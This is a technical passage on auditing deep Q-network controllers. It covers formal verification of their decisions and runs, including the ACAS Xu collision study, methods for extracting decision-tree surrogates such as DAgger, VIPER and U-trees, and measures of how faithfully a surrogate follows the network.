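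### Certifying the top action against noise

An auditor who cannot describe a situation in pixels can still take a real Atari frame and check whether small changes to it could alter the greedy action. Here $X$ is the set of all images within a small distance of the frame, and $Y$ is the set of all outputs in which another action ties with or beats the original one. As with estimation errors, if the changes can move each Q-value by at most $d$, an action gap of more than $2d$ guarantees that the greedy action stays the same, but it is hard to find a $d$ that is both valid and small.

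Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, tried this on 50 frames from the Atari game Q\*bert, with a limit of 30 minutes per frame. They compared an ordinary DQN with binarized networks, in which most weights and activations can take only two values. Binarized networks are harder to train, so the team kept the target network at full precision. They checked the DQN with Marabou and the binarized networks with mixed-integer programming.

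| Network | Average Q\*bert score | Frames with a proof, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 2,017 | 0 |
| Binarized, same layout | 498 | 39 |
| Binarized, two more layers | 2,033 | 26 |

The network that was easiest to verify played far worse than the DQN. The larger binarized network matched the DQN's score, and the solver still proved about half its properties. That is a real gain, but the properties were very weak because they only covered changes that added up to at most 0.01 across all pixels, on a normalised brightness scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, this is enough to change a single pixel by 1% of its range. The zero for the DQN means that Marabou ran out of time, so it isn't evidence that the DQN's choices were fragile.

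A designer can also use such bounds to choose actions while the controller runs. The controller would take the action with the highest worst-case Q-value across the noise range, even if another action scores better on the reading it received. This protects against a bad reading but may give up some reward when the reading is accurate.

More recent comparisons mostly use small inputs. Marzari and colleagues tested robustness to sensor noise on fully connected networks for cart-pole, a lunar-landing game and two aircraft tasks. As the number of properties grew, bound-propagation tools consistently beat exact solvers. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well across the tasks. Both track how each unit depends on the input, which removes much of the looseness in the hand calculation.

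### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe run

A controller can satisfy Corsi and colleagues' cart-pole property and still fail. It may push the cart to the right in every state the property covers, but the pole may already be falling too fast for any push to save it. It may also keep the pole upright while the cart drifts off the end of the track. The property doesn't rule out these failures because it concerns only the direction of a single push, and they build up over many pushes.

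Conversely, a verifier may find a bad choice in a state that no run ever reaches, but an auditor should not assume that a state it finds is unreachable. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 controllers for a simple navigation task with PPO and examined the best five. None of these collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs at which each would behave unsafely. In a further measurement, the same five had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%, so at least some dangerous states did occur during runs.

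To prove a property of whole runs, a verifier uses a model of the environment to track every state the controller could be in. It starts with a region of initial states and bounds the network's outputs over that region to find which actions are possible. It then computes where each of those actions would take the region, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats the process from there. If none of these shapes touches a forbidden state, the controller is safe for the number of steps computed.

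This method fails on long runs because the enclosing shapes grow too large. Suppose each step rotates a square region by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the rotated one has twice the area, and the next step rotates that larger square. After ten steps the area is 1,024 times too large, and most of it is states that no run would visit. If the enlarged region includes a forbidden state, the proof fails even though the controller may be safe. The region may also straddle a boundary where the greedy action changes, and the verifier must then follow both actions. With two actions, 20 steps can produce about a million branches.

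In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) measured how much the result depends on the shape used to enclose the reachable states. Their controllers were PPO networks that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so each result is an upper limit on the probability of failure. One controller had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The limit was 0.63 with boxes and 0 with octagons, which fit the reachable states more closely. The controller was the same, so the entire 0.63 came from using boxes. The longest runs they could typically check within three hours were between 6 and 20 steps, depending on the task, while a full cart-pole episode has 500.

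Amir and colleagues compare checking several consecutive decisions to verifying a much larger network. For example, twenty decisions by a 128-unit network involve 2,560 on/off states. Bounded model checking searches the first $k$ steps from every starting state. It can find failures, but it cannot rule out a failure at step $k + 1$.

They therefore use k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. The solver looks for $k$ consecutive steps that end in a forbidden state, starting from any state, not only real starting states. Any longer run that fails must end with such a sequence. If no such sequence exists and the first $k$ steps are also safe, the controller is always safe. If the solver finds one that begins in a state no run can reach, the result is inconclusive and the auditor has to try a larger $k$. With this method, Amir and colleagues proved properties of controllers for internet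 traffic, video streaming and job scheduling that earlier tools could not prove.

### The collisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and one of the most popular test cases in network verification. Its designers first computed a very large table for choosing among five instructions: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory. Each network covers one pairing of a previous instruction with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has six layers of 50 ReLU units and one output per instruction.

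As in a Q-network, the ranking of these networks' outputs determines the action. They were trained to copy a finished table, so they are not DQNs, which learn from rewards and their own estimates.

Much of the early work checked single decisions. One property states that if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching, the network must command a turn. Corsi and colleagues report that Neurify took between four and just over six minutes to check each of three properties on these networks. But even if the network commands a turn, the aircraft may still collide.

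Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the controller would prevent collisions. To make its task as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, a controlled aircraft that obeyed every instruction at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. A collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

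Their method works backwards from the collisions. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small regions and computed the states from which the aircraft could have reached each region one second earlier. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each region contained a limited number of distinct inputs, and ran the networks on those inputs to see which instruction they would have given. They kept only the states that led towards the collision, then stepped back another second. If a region runs out of possible predecessors, its collisions cannot happen. If the predecessors extend back beyond 60,760 feet, they form a complete route from a legitimate start to a collision.

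The search usually found such a route in under a minute. The rounding might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the routes on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the controlled aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause, because the two angles describe the same direction but are very different numerical inputs.

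Random testing would have revealed part of the problem. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude produced about 17 collisions each. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or roughly one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such runs, no collision involved a controlled aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

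They did obtain a proof for a narrower case, in which the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the system with rounded states. Bak and Tran state that the original system could still be unsafe. A developer could make the proof apply to the actual system by building the rounding into the controller, usually with only a small loss in performance.

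The study shows that a controller can pass single-step checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions. It examined an early prototype, so it provides no evidence about later versions. It also doesn't establish whether the collisions came from the original table or from the networks' imperfect copy of it.

### Exact answers for finite models

If the environment has a finite number of states, an auditor can avoid bounds altogether. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that starts from a formal description of the environment, listing each state, each action and the probability of every outcome. It asks the network for its action in the starting state, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. Since the network has settled every choice, what remains is a Markov chain, a set of states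 with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Storm, a program for analysing such chains, can then compute the probability $p(s)$ of ever reaching a forbidden state from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is itself forbidden and 0 if no forbidden state is reachable from it. Otherwise,

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, p(s')$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$.

One example from Gross and colleagues is Frozen Lake, a small grid in which a controller must reach a frisbee without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so the controller moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. They trained a neural network controller for 100,000 episodes and found that it falls in with a probability of 0.18. This figure is exact for unlimited play in the model, whereas any number of test runs would give only an estimate. They also found that the controller always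 reaches a certain square safely, and that whether it ever falls in depends on which way it slips from there.

COOL-MC runs the network without analysing its weights, so it works with any architecture, including deep Q-networks. The number of states limits what it can check. In a collision-avoidance game, the controller and two obstacles each have two coordinates, so a grid of side $n$ has about $n^6$ states. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the tool handled a grid of side 10 in about 55 minutes and one of side 11 in about 70. It failed at side 12, which has nearly three million states. Restricting the analysis to the actions the network chooses still made larger grids feasible, since Storm ran out of memory at side 10 on the full model, which includes every available action.

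The answer is exact only for the model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies *COOL-MC*'s method to medicine and cautions that policies verified on its model may not transfer directly to real clinics. Cart-pole raises a related problem because its four inputs vary continuously. An auditor would first have to round them to a grid, and the result would describe the rounded system, as in Bak and Tran's proof.

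### What is feasible in 2026

The results below come from different machines and years, so they indicate orders of magnitude more than firm limits.

| Input | Network | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 4 numbers | Small, fully connected | One decision | PREMAP mapped 75.5% of the unsafe inputs in 32 seconds (Marzari and colleagues) |
| Atari, 28,224 pixels | Ordinary DQN | One decision | No proofs for 50 frames at 30 minutes each (Lazarus and Kochenderfer) |
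| Pendulum, 2 numbers | Two layers of 64 units | 6 steps | Failure probability of at most 0.057, in about 70 minutes (Bacci and Parker) |
| ACAS Xu, rounded states | Six layers of 50 units each | Any | Proof for a fast aircraft in 32 minutes (Bak and Tran) |
| Grid game, 1.8 million states | Any | Any | Exact answer in about 70 minutes (Gross and colleagues) |

PREMAP, in the first row, finds the region where a network makes forbidden choices, rather than only reporting that one exists. Exact mapping takes much longer. On a small aircraft task, Marzari and colleagues report that a complete map took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP covered 91% of it in 12.8 seconds.

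An auditor with a cart-pole DQN can therefore expect useful answers about single decisions. For a DQN that reads pixels, proofs about even tiny changes to a frame were infeasible in the 2022 test, and the 2026 comparison includes no pixel-based controller. Controllers with a memory, such as R2D2, are also harder to verify because the same input can lead to different actions depending on what came before. For whole runs, Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks, so nobody can yet say reliably which closed-loop method works best.

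## How a small surrogate is extracted from a Q-network

Proofs about long runs of a network fail partly because every decision involves so many units. An auditor can instead build a surrogate, a smaller and more readable model that copies the network's choices. Most surrogates in this literature are decision trees. A tree for cart-pole might compare the pole's angle with one threshold and its angular velocity with another, then output the action stored at the leaf it reaches. Training a surrogate on the network's choices is called distillation, and the network that supplies them is called the oracle.

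### Copying the oracle's own rollouts

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to build a surrogate. The auditor runs the Q-network for a number of episodes, records each state with the action the network chose, and trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state.

The usual tree learner is CART, which dates from 1984. It starts with all the recorded states in one group, tries thresholds on each input number, and keeps the split that best separates the actions. It then splits each resulting group in the same way until every group contains only one action or the tree reaches a depth limit.

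Counting errors is a poor way to judge a split. Suppose a group has ten states, and the oracle pushes right in eight of them and left in two. A leaf that always pushes right makes two errors. One split puts five of the "right" states on one side and the other five states (three right, two left) on the other. Both new leaves still push right, so the tree still makes two errors, even though it is closer to isolating the "left" states. Entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, drops from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.49, so a learner that uses entropy counts the split as an improvement. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, show that the same problem arises when a tree minimises costs instead of errors, and they use entropy to avoid it.

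Cloning can work well for cart-pole. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recorded 750 episodes of a DQN with 38,531 parameters and trained trees of depth 2 to 9 on them, and these trees matched the DQN's performance. Harder tasks need much larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) cloned non-DQN networks that control teams of communicating agents, using 100,000 recorded choices and 50 input features. A tree of depth 15 had about 1,800 splits and one of depth 20 had about 4,200. A computer can easily process trees of this size, but a person cannot read one as a whole.

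### Why a cloned tree drifts

The recorded states all come from runs that the oracle controlled. A good cart-pole oracle keeps the pole nearly upright, so the record contains few states in which the pole leans far over. Once the tree makes a mistake, the pole may lean further than it ever did in the record. The tree's thresholds were not fitted to such states, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which tilts the pole even further. One extraction method is based on the non-divergent path length (NPL), the number of steps before the tree and the oracle first choose different actions.

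Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the oracle $\pi^*$ in a state from the oracle's own runs. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

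Suppose a copy disagrees in one state out of a thousand, and a run lasts 500 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the copy would average half a mistake per run. If the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the copy would lose about 107 steps on average. The bound allows for a loss of up to 250 steps. It is loose for many tasks, but Ross and colleagues point to cases where the loss does grow with the square of the run's length.

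Recording more of the oracle's runs may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to copy a human driver in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps did not make the controller fall off less often, because the driver's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., they copied a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The copy often ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck. These experiments did not involve DQNs or trees, but the failures came from the choice of training states, so they can also affect a tree copied from a DQN.

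### DAgger: training on the copy's own mistakes

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, adds the states that the copy itself reaches. For a tree copied from a DQN, it works as follows:

1. Run the oracle, and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a tree on the record.
3. Run the tree, and note the states it visits.
4. Query the oracle for the action it would choose in each of those states.
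5. Add these states and actions to the record, train a new tree on the whole record, and return to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the auditor keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

Suppose the pole is falling to the right and the tree wrongly pushes left. The run continues with the left push, so the pole falls further, but the recorded action is the oracle's, "right". The next tree then has an example of what to do in that situation. In the racing game, the copy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 new examples each.

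The oracle can also make some of the moves in the early rounds, when the copy is still poor. In the Mario experiment, the copy travelled 2,980 units per stage on average when it made all the moves after the first round, and 3,030 when the oracle's share of the moves halved with each round. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that the oracle's moves freed Mario from obstacles, so the record contained fewer near-identical states in which he was stuck.

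DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with $uT\epsilon_N$, plus a small constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any copy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the oracle takes over right after it. A wrong push loses little when the pole is nearly upright, but it can lose all the remaining reward when the pole is about to fall. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

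The method also depends on the oracle's outputs in states that the oracle may never reach. A DQN has had little training in such states, so its actions there may be poor. Li and colleagues add that these states can change the tree's structure, making it a less accurate picture of the oracle's normal behavior. An auditor may still want them in the record, because a gust of wind or a sensor fault could put the network in those states.

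### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues used to obtain their Pong trees, uses the oracle's Q-values to give more weight to states in which a wrong action could be costly. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the Q-value of the oracle's own choice, which for a greedy policy is the highest. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical when this difference is large.

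The weight equals the action gap when there are only two actions, as in cart-pole, but it can differ from the gap when there are more. Suppose that in some Pong state "up" and "up with fire" both score 0.7 and "down" scores −0.9. The action gap is 0, but the weight is 1.6, because a tree that chose "down" would probably lose the point.

VIPER follows DAgger's rounds, but before training it draws a new training set from the record, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. CART then builds the tree from this new set. Suppose the record holds 990 states with a weight of 0.02 and ten with a weight of 2. The ten critical states make up 1% of the record but just over half of the resampled set, so errors on them count far more when CART builds the tree. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds with ten rollouts in each.

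The theory behind the weights starts from an exact account of lost reward. If $J$ is now the negative of the expected total reward, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

where the states $s_t$ come from the copy's own runs. Each term is the reward that the copy gives up by taking its action once and then handing control to the oracle. Adding up these terms gives the full difference in reward between copy and oracle.

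From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound for the best copy produced over $N$ rounds:

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted error that any copy could achieve on the states from all the rounds, and the last term stays nearly constant as runs get longer. The factor $u$ no longer appears because each mistake is now weighted by the state in which it happens. A copy that often differs from the Q-network in harmless states, but almost never in critical ones, can therefore have a small bound.

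This bound is not guaranteed to hold for a tree extracted from a DQN. It holds only with a stated probability, and only if the number of rounds grows with the square of the run's length. It also assumes a type of learner that CART is not, so Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic. The bound further assumes access to the oracle's true Q-function, but a DQN provides only estimates. VIPER could therefore give too little weight to choices that the network misjudges, such as those about divers in Seaquest.

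### A copy that agrees 99% of the time and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues use an example in which a controller can move left, right or down to illustrate the problem with counting disagreements. In a version with specific numbers, the controller starts in the middle of a corridor that extends 99 squares in each direction. Reaching the right-hand end earns 299.5, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. One square before the left-hand end, the controller can go down to collect 300. All three outcomes end the run.

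The oracle moves left for 98 squares and then goes down. If it starts anywhere to the right of that exit, other than at the right-hand end, it also heads left, because a run lasts up to 300 steps and there is enough time to get there. Now compare two very simple copies on the squares that each one visits:

| Copy | Squares where it agrees with the oracle | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
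| Always right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The always-left copy makes one mistake, when it passes the exit, and loses 300. The always-right copy chooses a different action from the oracle 99 times, but it loses nothing on the first 98 because the oracle could still turn back and collect the 300. It loses 0.5 on the last step, onto the right-hand end.

The exact loss ranks these copies correctly, but VIPER's weight does not, because it depends on the worst possible action in a state, which may not be the one the copy chose. In this example, choosing "down" anywhere except at the exit ends the run with no reward. The lowest Q-value is therefore 0 in every square between the two ends, so these squares all have a weight of 300 and resampling does not change their proportions. Always-left would still have the lower weighted error.

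Li and colleagues build their trees using the value of the action that the tree actually chooses. In the Pong state above, VIPER gives the errors "up with fire" and "down" the same weight, 1.6. Li and colleagues' method assigns a loss of 0 to "up with fire" and 1.6 to "down". It uses only the oracle's own rollouts. This excludes states that the oracle never visits, but it is justified only if the tree stays close to those rollouts. A small tree may not, so they add a fixed penalty for each disagreement with the oracle. In tests that included a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, they report that their trees earned higher rewards than behavioural cloning and behaved more like the oracle.

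### Tree sizes, and what the trees can read

On Atari Pong, the weighting made a large difference. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees from VIPER and from plain DAgger that reached a given score. Their DQN averaged 21, the maximum score, over 50 rollouts.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point is expensive with either method. With VIPER, going from 20 to 21 takes a tree six times as large.

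These trees use hand-made features instead of the pixels that the DQN uses. The features are the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The network can therefore choose different actions for two screens with identical features, but the tree has to choose the same action for both.

The features also leave out the opponent's paddle. If a DQN relied on that paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' policy-gradient agents did, a VIPER tree could match its score in the ordinary game, but no rule in the tree could reveal this dependence. An auditor should therefore include some features that ought to be irrelevant.

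Extracting features from pixels can be partly automated. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that finds the objects in each image and gives the tree their coordinates. This makes the tree's splits readable, but the tree gets no information about any object the method misses.

Simpler tasks need much smaller trees. For a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also move right, Bastani and colleagues obtained a perfect score of 200 with a three-node tree, which has one comparison and two leaves. Their toy Pong tree had 31 nodes, while the network it copied had 600 units. A tree for a simulated running robot, by contrast, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189. All three trees were copied from policy-gradient networks.

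Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning worked much less well in their tests. One such method scored only 104.3 on cart-pole after 200,000 rollouts. The oracle makes the task easier by turning it into a prediction problem with known answers.

### Copying the Q-values as well

A surrogate that copies only the network's chosen actions does not show how much higher their Q-values were than those of the alternatives. Other methods copy the Q-values themselves, an idea that goes back to *Policy Distillation* (2015) by Andrei Rusu and colleagues. They transferred Q-networks into networks up to 15 times smaller without a loss of performance. They wanted to save computing power and combine several policies into one, so the result was still a neural network and no easier to read.

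Rusu and colleagues tried three training targets, which *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018) summarises. The small network could learn the Q-values directly, learn only the best action, or learn a set of probabilities computed from the Q-values. The probabilities worked best. The formula for them is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

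where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. For Q-values of 20.00 and 19.98, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, which provide very little guidance. A temperature of 0.01 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Low temperatures thus preserve the ranking of close actions, but they can also amplify differences that are only estimation errors.

*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) trains one tree for each action to imitate a DQN's Q-values. Each leaf contains a linear formula, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, so the predicted value can vary within a leaf. The training algorithm sends each new example to its leaf and adjusts that leaf's formula. If the formula stops improving while its error is still too large, the algorithm splits the leaf at the point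 that makes the Q-values on each side as uniform as possible.

The examples for training the surrogate come from two sources. Experience training uses the states the DQN visited during its own training, labelled with the finished network's Q-values. Active play runs the finished network, with random actions that become rarer over time, and labels the states it visits. The comparison covered several kinds of tree in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The DQN scored −126.4; a score of −200 means the car never reached the top.

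| Tree | Source of states | Average error in Q-values | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear leaves | DQN's training | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
| M5, constant leaves | DQN's training | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
| CART | DQN's training | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Linear model U-tree | DQN's training | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |
| Linear model U-tree | Active play | 0.475 | 453 | −149.9 |

M5 is an older tree learner. Of these five trees, the two with the smallest errors played worst. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the early part of the DQN's training, when it often chose badly. CART and M5 fit all of those states equally well, while the U-tree learner gives more influence to recent ones. The errors for active play come from a different set of states, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. Even so, the results show that a small average error in Q-values does not ensure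 good choices, because the controller must rank actions correctly in the states that matter.

On cart-pole, the U-tree from active play had 416 leaves and scored 148, while the DQN scored 176. A tree that copies only the choice of action can be far smaller, as Bastani and colleagues' three-node tree suggests, although they used a different oracle and a slightly different task. A tree that copies Q-values needs to be larger because it has to represent changes in those values even where the best action stays the same. U-trees can also work from pixels. In the mobile game Flappy Bird, they scored 103 with 229 leaves, while the DQN scored 123, but each split tested the value of a single pixel.

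*Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, 2019) also transfers a DQN's Q-function into trees. Its Q-BSP trees use binary space partitioning, which repeatedly cuts a region of states in two. They are trained with sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains many candidate trees, gives more weight to those that fit the incoming data, and replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. This lets the learner keep alternative splits as data arrives, whereas CART cannot undo an early split. *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues, 2020) develops this work further.

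A surrogate that outputs Q-values can be a set of fuzzy rules instead of a tree. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) uses rules such as "if the pole leans slightly right", which can apply to a state to varying degrees. It also points to evidence that distillation works better when the states come from running the student's own policy with some random actions, which agrees with the reasoning behind DAgger.

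### Soft trees

An ordinary tree sends a state down one branch at each comparison, whereas a soft decision tree, which Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2017, sends it down both with different probabilities. *SkillTree* (2024) describes how each node uses a weight for every input, plus a constant, to determine the probability of each branch. If the first node sends a state right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it right with probability 0.8, the state reaches the far-right leaf with probability 0.72, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.28.

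A soft tree's output changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can train it like a neural network. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, soft trees matched the cart-pole DQN's performance, but so did ordinary trees of similar depth.

That makes the loss of readability hard to justify on such a simple task. Each node of a soft tree combines all the inputs, and each state reaches every leaf to some extent, so an auditor cannot trace a choice along a single path. Because curved functions set the probabilities, an auditor also cannot check the tree with the simple linear constraints that Bastani and colleagues used for their toy Pong tree.

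An oblique tree is a compromise. Each node compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, but sends the state down only one branch. In one such tree for Mountain Car, with position $x$ and velocity $v$, the only comparison is

$$0.3072\,x - 34.55\,v \leq -0.1461$$

The car accelerates right if this condition holds and left otherwise. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, the rule amounts to accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. An ordinary tree would need many splits to approximate the same slanted boundary with a stepped one.

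### Choosing the training states

That rule comes from *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023), which tested how much the choice of training states affects the size of the tree. The paper compares three schemes on seven control tasks, with 30,000 states per scheme. The first uses states from the oracle's rollouts. The second picks random points from a box slightly larger than the region the oracle visits, and queries the oracle there. The third, called ITER, resembles DAgger. It starts with 20,000 states from the oracle's rollouts and adds 1,000 from the best tree's rollouts in each of ten rounds.

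The table gives the smallest depth at which an oblique tree solved the task, meaning that its average score reached a set threshold. An entry of "over 10" means that none of the tested trees did so.

| Task | Oracle | Oracle's rollouts | Random points | Tree's rollouts (ITER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | DQN | 1 | over 10 | 1 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | DQN | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
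| Mountain Car | DQN | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | over 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pendulum | TD3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

PPO and TD3 train networks that choose actions directly, so only the first three rows concern Q-networks.

Trees trained on the oracle's rollouts do poorly on tasks such as Pendulum because a good oracle quickly swings the pendulum upright and keeps it there. Most of the recorded states are then nearly identical, and few show how to swing the pendulum up. Random points cover more of the state space, but some describe impossible states and others lie in regions where the oracle chooses poorly. In Mountain Car, the DQN had learned to accelerate right in a region that its own runs never entered, and trees trained on random points copied this useless detail. ITER avoids such regions unless the tree's own runs lead there.

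ITER takes longer because it trains and tests new trees in every round. For cart-pole, one full comparison of depths 1 to 10 took about 34 minutes, while the oracle's rollouts took about 3. The resulting swing-up tree has only 890 parameters, and the Mountain Car tree has five. Engelhardt and colleagues count 534,534 and 134,656 for the corresponding DQNs, but these counts include the target network, which is needed only in training. The networks that choose the actions are half that size.

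Some of the trees scored higher than their oracles. ITER's trees did so at depth 1 on Acrobot and depth 4 on Mountain Car. This is a success for a developer who wants a simple controller, but an auditor needs to be more cautious, because a tree that outscores the network must act differently from it. ITER also favours such trees, since in each round it keeps the tree with the highest reward without checking which one agrees most often with the oracle.

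### Extraction methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly refine these techniques, and several apply to networks other than DQNs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts actor networks, which output actions directly, into large decision trees. It then prunes each tree step by step, so that a reader can follow how it becomes the smaller one.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) considers oracles with continuous actions, such as any force between −1 and 1. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf can produce only a limited set of forces. If the oracle outputs 0.37 and the leaf holds 0.5, the tree applies too much force, and such errors can disturb the motion. A tree copied from a DQN avoids this problem because the DQN also chooses from a fixed list of actions.

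*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) replaces the tree's thresholds with Voronoi cells, in which each point belongs to the nearest of a set of reference points. A critic, a network that estimates values, guides the process. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) stays close to Rusu and colleagues' approach, training much smaller networks on a larger network's Q-values so that the smaller ones can run on radio equipment. The student needs less computation, but an auditor would still have to check a neural network.

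Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether the tree should imitate the network. *SPOT* (2025), which optimises tree policies for a task, argues that imitation can be counterproductive because a small tree that imitates a complicated policy may perform worse than one that uses a simpler strategy. This is a strong argument against imitation for a developer who plans to deploy the tree. But an auditor of an existing network needs a tree that imitates it, since a tree with its own strategy provides no information about the network's choices.

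### The access each method needs

None of these methods requires the network's weights, so an outside auditor can use them when the developer will not share the network. Some require Q-values, and some require the auditor to be able to run the environment.

| Method | What it copies | Access to the network | Needs the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Choices | A record of states and actions | No, if a record exists |
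| Random points | Choices | Queries for actions | Only to find the range of states |
| DAgger and ITER | Choices | Queries for actions | Yes |
| VIPER | Choices, weighted by Q-values | Queries for Q-values | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' method | Choices, priced by Q-values | A record of states and Q-values | No, if a record exists |
| U-trees, active play | Q-values | Queries for Q-values | Yes |
| U-trees, experience training | Q-values | Queries for Q-values, plus the states from training | No |

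Like VIPER, Li and colleagues' method can use substitutes computed from action probabilities when a network has no Q-values.

An environment can be harder to obtain than Q-values. DAgger works by letting a poor controller make mistakes, so its early rounds would be dangerous on a real vehicle, though they are harmless in a simulator. An auditor who has only logs from a deployed network can only use methods that rely on the oracle's own runs, and those logs contain few examples of recovery from mistakes.

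## Measuring how faithfully a surrogate follows the network

Several extraction methods keep whichever tree earns the most reward, but a tree can earn a high reward without making the same choices as the network. An auditor therefore has to measure fidelity separately from reward, where fidelity is how closely the tree's behaviour matches the network's. Four measures are common, and the same tree can do well on one and badly on another.

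| Measure | States it usually covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching actions | States from the network's runs, or a grid | When the mismatches happen and what they cost |
| Difference in reward | Each controller's own runs | Different behaviour that earns the same reward |
| Error in Q-values | States from the network's play or training | Wrong rankings of nearly tied actions |
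| Non-divergent path length (NPL) | Runs from their first step to the first mismatch | Whether the mismatch mattered, and everything after it |

### Counting matching actions

The simplest measure is the share of test states in which the tree $\hat\pi$ picks the same action as the network $\pi^*$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\right]$$

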